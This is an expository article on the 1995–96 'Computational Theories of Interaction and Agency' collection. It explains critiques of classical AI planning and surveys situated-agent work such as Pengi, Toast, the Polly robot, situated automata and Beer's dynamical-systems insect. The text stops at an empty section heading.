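# Computational Theories of Interaction and Agency: the 1995–96 collection edited by Philip Agre and Stanley Rosenschein

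## From planning to interaction: the background and Agre's introduction, up to January 1995

*Computational Theories of Interaction and Agency* is a collection of research papers about how agents act in their surroundings. An agent, in this literature, is anything that senses and acts over time, such as an animal, a person, a robot or a program. Its environment is the surrounding circumstances that determine what its actions do. Philip Agre and Stanley Rosenschein edited the collection, which first appeared as a special double volume of the journal *Artificial Intelligence* (volume 72 in January 1995, volume 73 in February). MIT Press reprinted it in 1996 as a 767-page book. It contains an introduction by Agre and sixteen research papers, on topics that include frogs, a rescue robot for use in space, machine learning and laws for societies of artificial agents.

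Agre had earned a doctorate in computer science at MIT in 1988 but was moving out of the field. By 1996 he was at the University of California, San Diego, and he soon described himself as a social scientist. Rosenschein was a computer scientist who had published with Leslie Kaelbling, another contributor, since the mid-1980s.

The publisher's summary describes AI's interest as spreading from thought to action and from search spaces to physical environments. But AI already had a theory of action, and much of the new work began as criticism of it.

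### Planning and its troubles

That theory was planning. A planning program starts from a description of the current situation, a goal, and a set of possible actions, each with its preconditions and effects. It works out a sequence of actions that leads from the situation to the goal. A second program, the executive, then carries out the sequence.

Suppose a household robot has to fetch a pen from the kitchen. The planner produces a list: go to the kitchen door, walk through it, go to the drawer, open it, take the pen, come back. Walking through the door has a precondition (the door is open) and an effect (the robot is in the kitchen). That effect is a precondition of reaching the drawer. All the reasoning happens before the robot moves.

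In *Computation and Human Experience*, Agre traced the idea to a 1960 book by the psychologists George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram, *Plans and the Structure of Behavior*. They were rebelling against behaviourism, which in its extreme form treated organized behaviour as a string of separate responses to separate stimuli. They proposed instead that people run "Plans", mental structures made of smaller and smaller Plans, down to something like single muscle movements. A Plan, they wrote, was "essentially the same as a program for a computer". They said little about how people make new Plans. AI researchers took up that question and mostly treated execution as the easy part.

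In *What are plans for?* (1988), Agre and Chapman set out what they thought was wrong with this. David Chapman, Agre's fellow student at MIT, had already proved that constructing such plans runs into severe computational limits, which get worse as the descriptions of actions become more realistic. The kitchen errand shows another difficulty. If the door turns out to be shut, a precondition fails, and the executive can stop and ask for a new plan. But if there is a pen on a desk just outside the kitchen, no precondition fails, and a robot that sticks to its list walks past it. To take advantage of the pen, the executive would have to understand the errand as well as the planner does, but the scheme depends on the executive not needing that understanding.

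A plan also can't cover every movement of a real errand, so the executive must fill some of them in. One remedy is a library of ready-made subplans, such as a routine for opening drawers, each guaranteed to produce its result. Agre and Chapman doubted that anyone could guarantee such results in every kitchen. Plans refer to things by name, too. Researchers tested planners on simulated tables of toy blocks, where the instruction to put block A on block B came with both blocks already identified. In a real drawer, working out which object you want can take any amount of knowledge about the world.

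These objections are not equally strong. In his thesis, *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life*, finished that autumn, Agre (1988) conceded that complexity results, however tempting as arguments, are the wrong way to judge a theory of activity. Other researchers were also already working on the problem of the shut door, with systems that return to the planner whenever execution fails. Agre and Chapman compared this to "waiting for your car to hit something" before steering. The comparison is fair for the pen on the desk, since a missed opportunity never registers as a failure. It has less force against a system that monitors its surroundings well.

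They agreed that people use plans, but thought a plan was more like directions from a friend. Someone following directions is always deciding what to do next, uses the directions as one resource among several, and has to work out what they mean on a particular street.

### Pengi

If a plan is only a resource, something else has to produce the action. In *Pengi*, Agre and Chapman (1987) presented a program to show that moment-to-moment improvisation could produce it. The program, most of which Chapman wrote, played Pengo, an arcade game in which the player steers a penguin through a maze of ice blocks while bees chase it. A bee kills the penguin if it gets close enough, but the penguin can kill a bee by kicking a block so that it slides into the bee.

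Pengi had a visual system, a simple motor system, and between them a central system made entirely of combinational logic, meaning circuits whose output depends only on their current input. Such circuits store nothing, so the central system had nowhere to keep a plan. This simple machinery was enough because Pengi represented objects by their relation to the player and to what the player was doing. The-bee-I-am-chasing, for example, might be one bee now and a different one ten seconds later. A conventional program would instead give each bee a permanent label, such as BEE-34, and keep track of which was which. Agre and Chapman called Pengi's method deictic representation, after words such as "this" and "here" that depend on who is speaking and where. A rule about the-bee-I-am-chasing works for whichever bee fills the role, so the program never has to work out which bee it is.

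One of their examples shows how this differs from planning. The penguin is after a bee, but no ice block lines up with it. The penguin could kick one block sideways until it stopped against a second block, directly above the bee, and then kick it down at the bee. A planner would compose four steps (go to the block's left side, kick, go to its top, kick), and its executive would have to keep checking a long list of conditions to make sure the steps still made sense. Pengi instead reasoned about the situation afresh at every moment. That reasoning could include what might happen next, and Agre and Chapman complained that a colleague had read them as ruling out anticipation altogether.

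In a retrospective chapter, Agre (1997) concluded that Pengi was not the clear-cut alternative he and Chapman had hoped for. He wrote that the program viewed its world from above, as if from infinitely far away, much like the diagrams in AI papers. It had no body and so no strong sense of being anywhere in particular, which meant that any part of the screen might matter at any time. Because the game was hostile and partly random, Pengi could not rely on stable structures in its world, or on large patterns in its interactions with that world, to keep track of things. It could follow an object only by tracking it across the screen.

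Agre and Chapman were not alone. In *Penguins Can Make Cake*, Chapman recalled that several researchers, including himself, had realized independently in 1985 that activity does not need plans. Agre singled out Rodney Brooks, who was building mobile robots at MIT, and Rosenschein and Kaelbling, who were working on a mathematical account of how a machine's internal states carry information about its surroundings. Brooks published in 1986, as did Rosenschein and Kaelbling. Their technical concerns often differed from Agre's, and their work was less philosophical. In *An Architecture For Intelligent Reactive Systems*, Kaelbling (1987) stated the common ground in very moderate terms, saying that blindly following a plan is acceptable for simple tasks in carefully engineered settings, but not for more intelligent agents in other settings.

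### Mentalism, interactionism and the stack of bowls

Agre added a diagnosis to this common ground. In his thesis he called the problem mentalism, the habit of explaining behaviour chiefly by processes inside a mind set apart from the world. He considered it a preference for certain metaphors, chiefly "inside" and "outside", and thought it led researchers to answer every question by putting something in the head. If an agent has to think about the world, they give it a model of the world. If there are many possibilities, they give it a process that runs through them internally. AI called this process "search", though in ordinary English a search happens between a person and something in the world, such as a messy workbench with the tin-snips buried in it.

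Agre preferred interactionism, which explains behaviour by the way an agent and a familiar environment work together. It distinguishes machinery, the physical or computational mechanism inside an agent, from dynamics, the recurring patterns of interaction between an agent and its environment over time.

His simplest example is a stack of bowls in a kitchen cupboard. You take a bowl, use it, wash it, and put it back on top. Over the weeks, the bowls you never use sink to the bottom. Nobody intends this, most people never notice it, and nobody needs a mental representation of it. The pattern depends on facts about the world, such as gravity and the tendency of stacks to stay as they are, and on your reliably putting bowls back on top. Using every bowl for a single party will scramble the order. For Agre, a dynamic is a theorist's description of what happens, not a cause of it.

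Another of his examples shows what goes wrong when an observer looks only inside the agent. The lifts in his building at MIT were badly designed, and several would stop for one waiting passenger. Riders learned that there was usually nobody there when the doors opened, so they habitually pressed the "door close" button after barely a glance. Visitors remarked on how rude the residents were. But the habit outlasted almost ten years of staff turnover, so the lifts explain it better than the residents' character does.

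Agre concluded from this that researchers trying to explain or build something should begin with the dynamics and then postulate the simplest machinery that could take part in them. He wrote that computer scientists, who had been winning prizes for inventing new machinery, ought to win them for getting rid of it.

Agre admitted that mentalism, being a set of metaphors, cannot be disproved, and the same must hold for interactionism. The thesis also covers only adults acting alone in settled routines, and it has no account of learning. It depends on the claim that the everyday world is benign, which Agre later explained to mean that culture and experience support us well enough that we need not prepare for difficulties without some specific reason to expect them. That is plausible for a kitchen but plainly false of the maze full of bees in the program that made his name, so the program tested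 his ideas in the kind of world they fitted least.

### Vera and Simon's objection

The most searching criticism came from within the tradition that Agre was attacking, which Herbert Simon had done much to found with Allen Newell. In *Situated Action* (1993), Alonso Vera and Simon replied to a group of critics, including Agre, Chapman, Brooks and the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, who held that action depends on the concrete situation in ways that symbolic AI could not capture. Vera and Simon argued that symbolic AI could capture this dependence, and they cited the critics' own programs as proof.

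Their argument depends on defining a symbol as a pattern that a system can tell apart from other patterns and that stands for something. A symbol system turns what it senses into such patterns, stores and transforms them, and turns some of them into movement. This definition doesn't require a plan, or a symbol that always refers to the same object. So the-bee-that-is-chasing-me is "a perfectly good symbol", and Pengi, which uses internal markers to follow objects on the screen, is a symbol system. Brooks's robots are symbol systems too, because although they have no central model of their world, they convert sonar readings into a map of nearby obstacles and compute from it which way to turn.

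Vera and Simon also worked in the opposite direction and built a conventional symbolic program that behaves in a situated way. It solves the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a pile of disks of different sizes. The player must move the pile to another peg one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The textbook solution breaks the task into moving smaller and smaller piles and keeps a list of unfinished goals in memory. It can run without checking the puzzle, so it fails if somebody moves a disk partway through. Vera and Simon's program checks the pegs and finds the largest disk that is not yet in place. If that disk can move to its destination, the program moves it. If not, the program makes moving the largest disk in the way its new goal, and repeats this step until some move is possible. It checks the pegs again after each move, so it needs no list of goals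 and can continue after an interruption.

Vera and Simon defended plans just as firmly. Suchman had written that a canoeist may plan a course through rapids but abandons the plan once in the water. They replied that a good plan for rapids is a strategy that combines a rough path with ways of getting back to it, which keeps emergencies few. They also cited evidence that beginners at the Tower of Hanoi often play by looking, roughly as the second program does, and with practice tend to shift towards planning the movement of whole piles. This is hard to reconcile with the view that people rely less on plans as they become more skilled.

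Agre (1993), in *The Symbolic Worldview*, answered Vera and Simon in the same volume of *Cognitive Science*. He restated the dispute in a message of May 1996, calling Simon brilliant and the debate frustrating. In his view, Vera and Simon treated anyone who departed from mentalism as a behaviourist, and anyone who departed from their idea of scientific objectivity as a relativist. He thought the work under review was neither behaviourist nor relativist, and that it sought an alternative to both mentalism and behaviourism. In his 1997 chapter, he also explains that such disputes keep recurring because AI's key words can be used narrowly or broadly. Researchers use "planning" for a specific family of algorithms when they build something, but for almost any orderly behaviour when they describe people, so someone can always redescribe a new program in the old terms and call it "nothing new".

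In a separate response, William Clancey accused Vera and Simon of making a category error by treating processes in the nervous system as the same kind of thing as the symbols that people write and read.

Vera and Simon were right that Pengi has internal representations, and Agre and Chapman had said as much when they presented deictic representation as a theory of representation. Chapman had sometimes been less careful, writing that in concrete activity representation "mostly just gets in the way", and that claim did not hold up. But this point established little, because Vera and Simon were willing to count even the firing of a neuron as a symbol, and so broad a category does not help a designer decide which symbols a given agent needs, or how many. Their own puzzle-solver can drop its list of goals because the pegs hold the state of the puzzle where the program can see it, so any explanation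 of why the simpler program works has to include the pegs. This is very close to what Agre meant by dynamics. Simon himself had written decades earlier that an ant's winding path reflects the beach it crosses more than anything in the ant, and Agre had complained in his thesis that Simon dropped the insight a page later.

Vera and Simon's doubt that the approach would extend to complex tasks was harder to answer. A chimpanzee that is shown hidden food by a roundabout route will later take the most direct way back to it, which seems to require a lasting, flexible representation of the terrain. A group at Carnegie Mellon found that its robots, which navigated well indoors, failed badly outdoors. Arguing over definitions could not settle whether agents with simple machinery would get much further than insects and video games.

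### The proposal of January 1995

The quarrel over symbols hardly matters in *Computational Research on Interaction and Agency*, Agre's (1995) introduction to the double volume. According to its abstract, researchers using "a great diversity of formalisms and architectures" were all looking for principled characterizations of how agents interact with their environments, which they used both to analyse living agents and to design artificial ones. Logicians and builders of neural networks can both do this. The volume includes a logical theory of what a robot knows about the things around it, which Vera and Simon would have readily recognized as symbolic.

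The thesis gives the best clue to what makes a characterization principled. A designer should explain why a device ought to work, and Agre thought AI researchers had been giving the wrong kind of explanation. One approach was to prove that the device solves every case of some formally defined problem, but in practice either the problem was too simple to resemble the world or the computation was too large to finish. Another relied on rules of thumb, with no reason to expect success. But the device need not handle every conceivable case if a description of its interaction with its environment can show which cases will actually arise.

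This is why studying the environment comes before choosing an architecture, the overall design of the agent's machinery. In the bowl example, a robot that has to fetch a bowl in current use could keep a record of every bowl and when it last left the cupboard. But if people in that kitchen always return bowls to the top, the robot can take the top one. Whether it needs the record depends on the kitchen and can't be determined by studying the robot alone. The introduction's own example of this kind of simplicity is Toast, a program that acts as a short-order breakfast cook and decides what to do next by a very simple mechanism.

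The priority concerns explanation more than the order of work. In his thesis, Agre advises working out dynamics and machinery together, since each constrains the other, and warns against deciding what a device should compute before asking whether anyone could build it.

The other half of the proposal, that one description can serve both biology and engineering, is bolder than it looks. Agre believed that human activity is the way it is for good reasons, and that those reasons should apply to robots as much as to people. In the same year, he and Chapman wrote more cautiously that they did not know whether questions about using plans had the same answers for robots as for people. A frog and a robot may face the same obstacle with quite different bodies, so a description of the obstacle alone will not serve for both. It has to include what each can sense and do, and describing the agent and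 the obstacle together is much harder.

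## Papers on how a structured environment lets a simple agent succeed, 1995

Agre's own attempt to describe an agent and its surroundings together was Toast, a program he wrote with Ian Horswill, then a robotics graduate student at MIT. Toast cooks several breakfast dishes at once in a simulated kitchen. *Lifeworld Analysis* (1997), by Agre and Horswill, explains how it works.

### Toast

Every object in the kitchen has a type, such as egg or pan, and a state. An action requires objects of certain types in certain states, and changes only those objects. Mixing, for instance, requires a bowl, some batter and a clean spoon, and leaves the batter mixed and the spoon dirty.

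Most of the objects are either tools or materials. A tool, such as a spoon, is not part of the finished food and is easy to reset by washing. A material, such as an egg, ends up in the food and passes through a fixed chain of states. An egg for scrambling goes from unbroken to broken to beaten to cooked. In each state the cook can do only one thing to the egg, so the cook only has to decide when to do it. The cook can also pick any egg, because customers order a dish rather than a particular egg.

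On each tick of the simulator's clock, Toast goes through these steps:

1. Choose a material that is already on its way to becoming food.
2. Look up the action that will move it to its next state.
3. If the action needs tools, choose objects of the right types.
4. If those tools are all in their reset state, perform the action.
5. If not, choose one that needs resetting and reset it, for example by washing it.

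Agre and Horswill wrote many versions of the program, with very different control structures. This sketch covers what the versions had in common.

In the published sample run, the cook has to make an omelette, two pancakes and a slice of toast, set the table, and then clean up. It adds three eggs to the omelette batter, beats it, and puts a pan with a pat of butter on a burner. While the butter melts it starts the toaster, and while the bread browns it sets out a knife, a fork and a spoon. When the toaster pops, it butters the slice. By then the butter in the pan has melted, so it pours in the omelette batter. It starts on the pancakes, stops after adding the baking powder to fold the omelette, goes back to add milk and an egg, and soon stops again to flip the omelette. At each tick, the Toast program only has to find something it can move a step further, whereas a planner would have to schedule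 all this in advance, using estimates of how long butter takes to melt.

The program stores neither this sequence nor a record of each dish's progress, because the state of the food shows what has happened so far and determines what comes next. If someone else flipped a pancake, Toast would find it flipped and carry on from there, while an executive working through a list might flip it back.

Toast's lookup table contains the recipes, but Toast does not reason about how one dish might interfere with another. Dishes could compete for bowls and burners, since a bowl of half-made batter can't hold anything else. Agre and Horswill observe that people mostly solve this problem by having enough bowls, and only occasionally by scheduling. In their sample run, the cook likewise uses one pan for the omelette and another for each pancake, and washes nothing until all the food is on the table. With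 a single pan, the order of the dishes would matter. Timing also matters, because the chain of states for a pancake ends in "burnt", and nothing resets a burnt pancake.

The simulated kitchen is a much easier environment than Pengi's maze of bees. Its designers gave every object a type and a state, so the program did not have to recognize eggs through a camera, whereas Horswill's robot had no such information supplied to it.

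### Polly and the carpet

In *Polly* (1993), Horswill described a robot that gave tours of the seventh floor of MIT's AI laboratory. Polly roamed the corridors until someone approached. Then it offered a tour and asked the visitor to accept by waving a foot, because its camera pointed downwards and could see only people's legs and feet. It took in fifteen images a second, each just 64 by 48 pixels, and its program had fewer than a thousand lines, not counting device drivers and data structures.

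To avoid obstacles, Polly had to work out which side had more open floor. A common way to do this is stereo vision, in which two cameras film the same scene and a program matches distinctive features, usually edges, between the two images. The shift of each feature from one image to the other gives its position in space. The program then projects the features onto the floor, and any part of the floor with no features projected onto it is free. But the matching takes a lot of computation, and the carpet on the seventh floor looks plain from a distance, so it has no features to match.

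The robot Polly used one camera and a much simpler method. It scanned each column of the image from the bottom up until it reached a pixel with texture, meaning a marked local change in brightness. The pixels below these stopping points formed a patch of carpet, and the robot turned towards the side where the patch was tallest.

In *Analysis of Adaptation and Environment*, Horswill showed that a method that looks like a lucky trick is the stereo method with three substitutions, each safe under a condition he could state.

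Stereo gives distances in real units, but a robot choosing between left and right only has to know which distance is greater. Any measure *m* that strictly increases with distance will give the same answer, because *x* > *T* exactly when *m*(*x*) > *m*(*T*). So an uncalibrated measure can replace a calibrated one, provided that the robot uses it only for comparisons, which is a condition on the task rather than the building.

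Height in the image is one such measure. For a level camera with focal length *f* at height *h* above a flat floor, a point on the floor at distance *Z* appears *fh*/*Z* below the centre of the image, so more distant points appear higher up. Horswill proves that the same ordering holds for a camera tilted downwards, like Polly's. Image height can therefore replace stereo, provided that the floor is flat, that obstacles rest on it without overhanging, and that the robot can tell floor from obstacle. Horswill calls the first two conditions the ground plane constraint. A table violates it because the near edge of the tabletop hangs in the air. In the image, that edge lines up with a piece of floor farther away, so the robot would overestimate how much room it has.

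Telling floor from obstacle can be harder in general than measuring distance. It was easy on the seventh floor because the carpet was plain and the obstacles were textured, so a texture detector could replace a floor detector. Horswill calls the condition that allows this the background texture constraint. In its formal version, the carpet may have markings if they are fine enough for the detector to filter out, but the obstacles must have coarser ones, no surface may be too close to the camera, and the lighting must be even.

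### Conditional equivalence and habitat

Horswill then generalizes by calling two agents conditionally equivalent, given some constraint *C*, if they behave equivalently in every environment that satisfies *C*. The criterion for equivalent behavior depends on the task, and often it requires only that both agents succeed or both fail. An agent's habitat is the set of environments in which it works.

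Suppose that a designer turns a general agent *g* into a specialized agent *s* through *n* substitutions, and that each one preserves behaviour given its own constraint, *C*₁ to *C*ₙ. Then *s* works in any environment that satisfies all the constraints and in which *g* works:

H_s ⊇ H_g ∩ C_1 ∩ … ∩ C_n

H_s and H_g are the habitats of the two agents, and each C here is the set of environments that satisfy that constraint. The relation is "contains" rather than "equals" because *s* may also work in environments where *g* fails, and because a constraint may be stricter than necessary.

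If the laboratory laid a new carpet with broad stripes, the floor would still be flat and the furniture would still stand on it, but the stripes would set off the texture detector. Polly would find a stripe almost immediately as it scanned up each image column, so every column would come out short and the robot would act as if obstacles surrounded it. Stereo should work better than before, since the stripes would give it features to match. The derivation shows that Polly needs the background texture constraint only to tell floor from obstacle, so the designer could keep the comparisons of image height and replace just the texture detector. A colour detector would work if the carpet had a distinctive colour.

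Polly's real failures fit this analysis. Horswill found that the robot could follow corridors on the third to eighth floors of the laboratory's building, but on the ninth, where the floor was very shiny, it braked for reflections of the ceiling lights. Strong shadows also stopped it, and it could mistake the border between two carpets for an obstacle. In each case something harmless looked like texture. The robot had the opposite problem in some areas at Brown University, where the boundary between floor and wall was too faint for its edge detector. This error is more dangerous because the robot may drive into a wall it can't see, whereas braking for a shadow only delays it by a few seconds.

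The formula guarantees that *s* will do as well as *g* only when the constraints hold. If one fails, someone still has to work out what the robot will do. Shadows, for example, break the requirement of even lighting, but most were too diffuse to trigger the detector, and Polly drove on.

Critics can fairly call a machine like this brittle if a new carpet can disable it. Horswill replies that the stereo system is specialized too, though less obviously. It can't measure a plain floor, so it has to fill the gap by treating the surface as smooth and flat. This assumption holds for office floors but would be disastrous at the edge of a cliff made of plain material. He thought that general systems were extremely rare, and that hidden assumptions were hard to find because researchers may unconsciously choose test data that fit those assumptions.

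This answer helps the designer, who learns what the robot depends on and which part to change for a new building. It helps the robot much less. Polly's program doesn't state that floors are flat, so Polly has no general way to detect that it has left its habitat. Horswill suggests giving a robot several kinds of detector and letting it switch between them, but the robot would need enough information to choose the right one. The guarantee is also relative, because the derivation describes Polly's habitat in terms of the stereo system's habitat and doesn't establish where stereo itself works.

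### When a robot can do without a planner

Horswill applies the same method to the question that had divided Agre from Vera and Simon. He starts from a conventional planner that works out routes from a detailed map. In an office building, a robot spends nearly all its time in corridors and has real choices only at intersections. If its goal is always an intersection, it can plan over a simple graph of corridors and ignore the detailed map.

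The corridors of the seventh floor form a grid, four intersections by two. In a grid, any move that brings one of Polly's coordinates closer to the goal's is part of some correct route. So Polly can replace the planner with rules such as "if the goal lies to the north, turn north at the next chance." Between intersections it still has to remember which way it chose, but it is soon facing that way, so its orientation serves as the memory. "Polly stores its state in its motor," Horswill writes. He compares this to bartenders who use the position of a glass on the bar to keep track of which drink they are mixing and how far they have got.

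Choosing corridors and driving along them are separate problems, so a designer can decide whether each one needs a planner. In a building with an irregular layout, an agent could use a planner to choose corridors and a simple rule to steer along them. If the corridors formed a grid but were cluttered, it could choose them with a simple rule but might need a planner to steer. On this account, the need for planning depends partly on the building's design.

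Polly gave its tours using plans that Horswill wrote by hand. These plans were more fragile than the navigation rule. If the robot missed a landmark, the rule put it back on course as soon as it recognized another one, but the tour plans had no way to recover. Polly was worst at recognizing places. It identified the kitchen by comparing what it saw with stored images, and succeeded in all ten trials when heading east and eight of ten when heading west. After someone moved the water bottles in the kitchen doorway, it could not recognize the kitchen at all when heading west.

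Horswill used his method mainly on systems that already worked, because he seldom understood his sensors and surroundings well enough for his first idea to be robust. He warned that a derivation from plausible but false constraints is wasted effort. He did not offer the method as a general way to build agents, and he declined to say when specialization is a good idea. He hoped, though, that engineers would eventually collect enough proven substitutions to design specialized agents from something like a cookbook.

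Horswill (1994), in *Specialization of Perceptual Processes*, reported that his laboratory had put Polly's low-level navigation on three other robots and that a commercial version of its collision avoidance was available. This shows that the algorithms spread, but not that anyone used the proofs to design a new robot. Agre wanted descriptions of interaction to guide both explanation and design, and Horswill's paper in the collection does much more for explanation.

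Lyons and Hendriks (1995), in *Exploiting Patterns of Interaction to Achieve Reactive Behavior*, came closer to automatic design. Their method takes a model of the environment, finds dynamics in it that an agent could exploit, and turns them into descriptions of actions for a planner to use. They worked through examples with a robot that puts together kits of parts. The method depends on having a good model, which Horswill rarely had.

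### Keeping the world in order

Horswill took the building as he found it, but an agent that works only in certain surroundings can also keep them that way. Hammond, Converse and Grass called this stabilization in their paper for the double volume. Hammond and Converse had introduced the idea in *Stabilizing Environments to Facilitate Planning and Activity* (1991). They pointed out that researchers usually assumed that agents find regularities in the world, although an agent that stays in one world for a long time can also create and maintain them.

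Agre and Horswill give the example of a driver who always puts the car's flashlight back in the same place and keeps its batteries fresh. The driver will have light if the car breaks down at night, so he or she needn't plan for that before each trip. Unlike the bowls in Agre's cupboard, which end up sorted without anyone intending it, the flashlight is there because someone maintains it.

The driver has to keep up that maintenance, replacing batteries even in years when the car never breaks down. Stabilization replaces many small acts of planning with a habit, which is worthwhile only if the habit is a small burden compared with the trouble it prevents.

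*The Intelligent Use of Space* (Kirsh, 1995) examines what people do over minutes and seconds, rather than long-term arrangements such as keeping a flashlight in the car. David Kirsh, a cognitive scientist at San Diego, drew on videos of people cooking, assembling and packing, on everyday observation, and on experiments with Tetris players. He classified spatial arrangements by whether they make choice, perception or calculation easier.

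His own kitchen shows how arranging a space can simplify choices. When he makes a salad, he washes the vegetables at the sink and chops them at a board where he keeps his knives. A dry tomato beside the sink needs washing, and a tomato beside the board needs chopping. At each station he considers only a few of the things he could do with a tomato, and he hardly has to remember the steps.

Kirsh's example for perception is a cook who had to arrange sliced tomatoes, mushrooms and peppers evenly around an oval platter she had never used. To avoid running out of tomatoes halfway round, she laid out each vegetable's slices in a row instead of counting them and measuring the platter. People judge length more accurately than area or volume, so she could see at a glance how much of each she had left.

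His example for calculation comes from an earlier study of people on a diet. An interviewer asked a man to serve three-quarters of his daily allowance of cottage cheese, which was two-thirds of a cup. The man, who said he had studied calculus, measured out two-thirds of a cup, shaped it into a circle, marked a cross on it, took away one quarter and served the rest. This gave him the correct amount, half a cup, without having to multiply the fractions.

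Kirsh distinguishes such arrangements from ordinary physical preparation by imagining an oracle that instantly answers any question the agent asks. The cook's rows were useful only as information, because an oracle could have told her how many slices she had left. Cutting the tomatoes was physical preparation, because she would have had to do it even with an oracle.

Most of these examples are observations rather than experiments, and Kirsh conceded that nobody could meaningfully estimate how much computation such arrangements save. He also accepted that even experts have to stop and deliberate once things go far enough wrong. Like Toast, the real short-order cooks he watched kept track of their work by leaving it in view. They grouped the ingredients for each order and left utensils next to whatever they would use next, "as if to mark their place in their plan". But Kirsh assumed that the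 cooks also had a plan.

Marcel Schoppers described the controller for a robot that NASA was designing to retrieve astronauts or equipment adrift from the Space Shuttle. The robot would work in orbit, where nobody can keep the surroundings in order. Its controller had to rely heavily on predictions of how objects move there, but also detect when something unexpected had made those predictions wrong.

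## Papers on knowledge, dynamics, learning and societies of agents, 1995

A controller can detect a failed prediction only if something inside it varies with the state of the world. Rosenschein and Kaelbling had spent ten years working out what such variation means and when it counts as knowledge. Their paper in the double volume, *A Situated View of Representation and Control*, turns their answer into a method for designing agents.

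### Knowledge without sentences

*Formal Theories of Knowledge in AI and Robotics* (Rosenschein, 1985) presented the theory of situated automata, in which knowledge is a correlation between a machine's state and its surroundings. The usual view in AI was that a machine knows a fact if it stores a sentence expressing that fact in a formal language, or can derive the sentence from others it stores. In Rosenschein's theory, a part *x* of a machine that can hold different values, such as a wire or a memory register, carries the information that *p* in a world state *s* if *p* is true in every possible world state in which *x* has the same value as in *s*.

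For example, a switch in a door frame might send current down a wire only when the door is shut. The live wire then carries the information that the door is shut, although the machine contains no sentence about doors. If that door is the only way out of the room, the wire also carries the information that nobody can leave. But if the switch can jam, the wire could be live while the door is open, so it carries neither piece of information.

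Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1986), in *The synthesis of digital machines with provable epistemic properties*, pointed out that knowledge in this sense satisfies S5, a standard logic of knowledge, without any stored formulas. In S5, whatever an agent knows is true, and the agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows, which no person does. A truth of arithmetic holds in every possible state, so by this definition every wire carries it, even a disconnected one. The definition covers what a designer could conclude from the state of the wire, but not whether the machine uses that information.

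To get from a description of the world to a circuit, Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1990), in *The Synthesis of Intelligent Real-Time Systems*, have the designer state how the world changes and what each value of the inputs and the register should mean. These choices determine the register's next value at every tick of the clock:

f(u, v) = R(S(M_in(u) ∩ M(v)))

The current input is *u* and the register's current value is *v*. M_in and M turn these values into the conditions they stand for, and ∩ combines the two conditions. S gives what must then be true one tick later, and R returns the register value that captures as much of this as possible.

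Their example is a register that tracks the age of someone called Fred with a bit and a number. The value [1, 14] means that Fred is at least 14, and a bit of 0 means that the register carries no information about his age. Suppose the register holds [1, 14] and receives an input meaning "at least 16". Both conditions are true, so Fred is at least 16. He won't be any younger at the next tick, so the new value is [1, 16]. Working through the other cases gives a small circuit that keeps the larger of two valid numbers. If the designer adds the fact that 18-year-olds can vote, a comparator that checks for a valid number of 18 or more carries the information that Fred can vote.

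A program called Ruler automates this derivation. The designer writes facts about the world as logical rules, and Ruler proves what must be true next and turns the proofs into a circuit. Ruler does all the theorem-proving before the machine runs, so the circuit can update in a fixed time at each tick. The circuit may be large, though, because the number of logic gates grows exponentially in the worst case.

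Kaelbling and Rosenschein, in *Action and Planning in Embedded Agents* (1990), treated goals the same way. They defined having the goal *p* as carrying the information that *p* implies one fixed overall goal, which they called Nirvana. A second program, Gapps, compiles goals into circuits. In one example, a robot that can push blocks and talk has three goals, in order of priority: not to crash, to get a block into room 3, and not to bother people. If the block is in a corner, the robot can't get behind it without touching a wall, so it gives up the last goal and asks someone to move the block. Once the block is clear, the robot goes back to pushing. While it runs, it takes the action attached to the first condition that is true, without reasoning about its goals.

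They also kept a role for planners. When there are too many situations to compile in advance, a planner can run alongside the circuit. They counted the planner as part of perception because it "perceives" that a certain sequence of actions would reach the goal. An agent that has to get to a room takes the first step of a plan if one is ready, heads roughly towards the room if time is short, and otherwise sits still until the planner finishes. This makes a plan one resource among several, much as Agre and Chapman had wanted.

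The guarantees hold only if the designer's description of the world is true, so Rosenschein and a visiting student, Michal Irani, tried a version with probabilities. In the original, if one part of a machine carries *p* and another carries *q*, the two together carry both, so a designer can build the parts separately. Probabilities don't combine this way. Rain is likely if the pavement is wet, but much less likely if you also notice a sprinkler. To address this, they had the designer assert limits on certain probabilities that hold even when the agent's information is partial.

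Yves Lespérance and Hector Levesque also used a logic of knowledge, but to specify what a robot has to know before it can act. A robot that knows an object is two metres ahead can fetch it without knowing where it or the object is on a map. Their logic formalizes the idea behind Pengi's the-bee-I-am-chasing.

### Beer's coupled systems

Rosenschein and Kaelbling modelled the agent and its environment as two interacting automata that change state at the ticks of a clock. Randall Beer, of Case Western Reserve University, described the same pair in continuous time. In *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on Agent-Environment Interaction*, the agent's state x_A and the environment's state x_E change according to two coupled equations:

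dx_A/dt = A(x_A; S(x_E))

dx_E/dt = E(x_E; M(x_A))

A and E are the laws by which the agent and the environment change. S stands here for the environment's effect on the agent through the agent's senses, and M for the agent's effect on the environment through its movements. Beer uses "dynamics" to mean the mathematics of such change, whereas Agre used the word for recurring patterns like the sinking bowls. The two uses are connected because, in the equations, each system continually alters the other, so the pair can behave in ways that neither would alone.

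Beer demonstrated this with a simulated six-legged insect. Each leg had a foot that could be up or down, a sensor for the leg's angle, and five artificial neurons, all connected to one another, that controlled it. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly selects and varies the best of a population of candidates, adjusted the connections to make the insect walk as far as possible in a fixed time.

The experiment varied whether the angle sensors worked while the controllers evolved. Controllers that always had sensors stopped walking without them, while those that never had sensors produced a stepping rhythm on their own. Controllers whose sensors worked only some of the time could walk with or without them, and used the feedback to adjust their rhythm when it was available. Successful six-legged controllers produced the tripod gait of fast-walking insects, in which three legs support the body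 while the other three swing.

The sensor-dependent controller is the most interesting of these. If the leg is held at a fixed angle, the five neurons settle into a steady state. In the walking insect, the neurons' activity moves the leg, and the new angle changes the steady state they are heading towards, so they never reach it. The stepping rhythm exists only while the network and the leg are connected, so studying the network alone would not reveal it.

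This case illustrates Agre's point more exactly than the bowls or the lifts do, because Beer could vary the connection and see the behaviour disappear. It is also very small, since the most detailed analysis covers a single leg with five neurons. The pictures of states and trajectories that make that analysis understandable become hard to draw for larger networks.

Michael Arbib and Jim-Shih Liaw explained how frogs use "schemas", units of perception and action that work in parallel, to approach prey, avoid predators and detour around barriers. They showed how networks of neurons could implement these schemas, and argued that robots could use them too.

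### Learning from the states that come up

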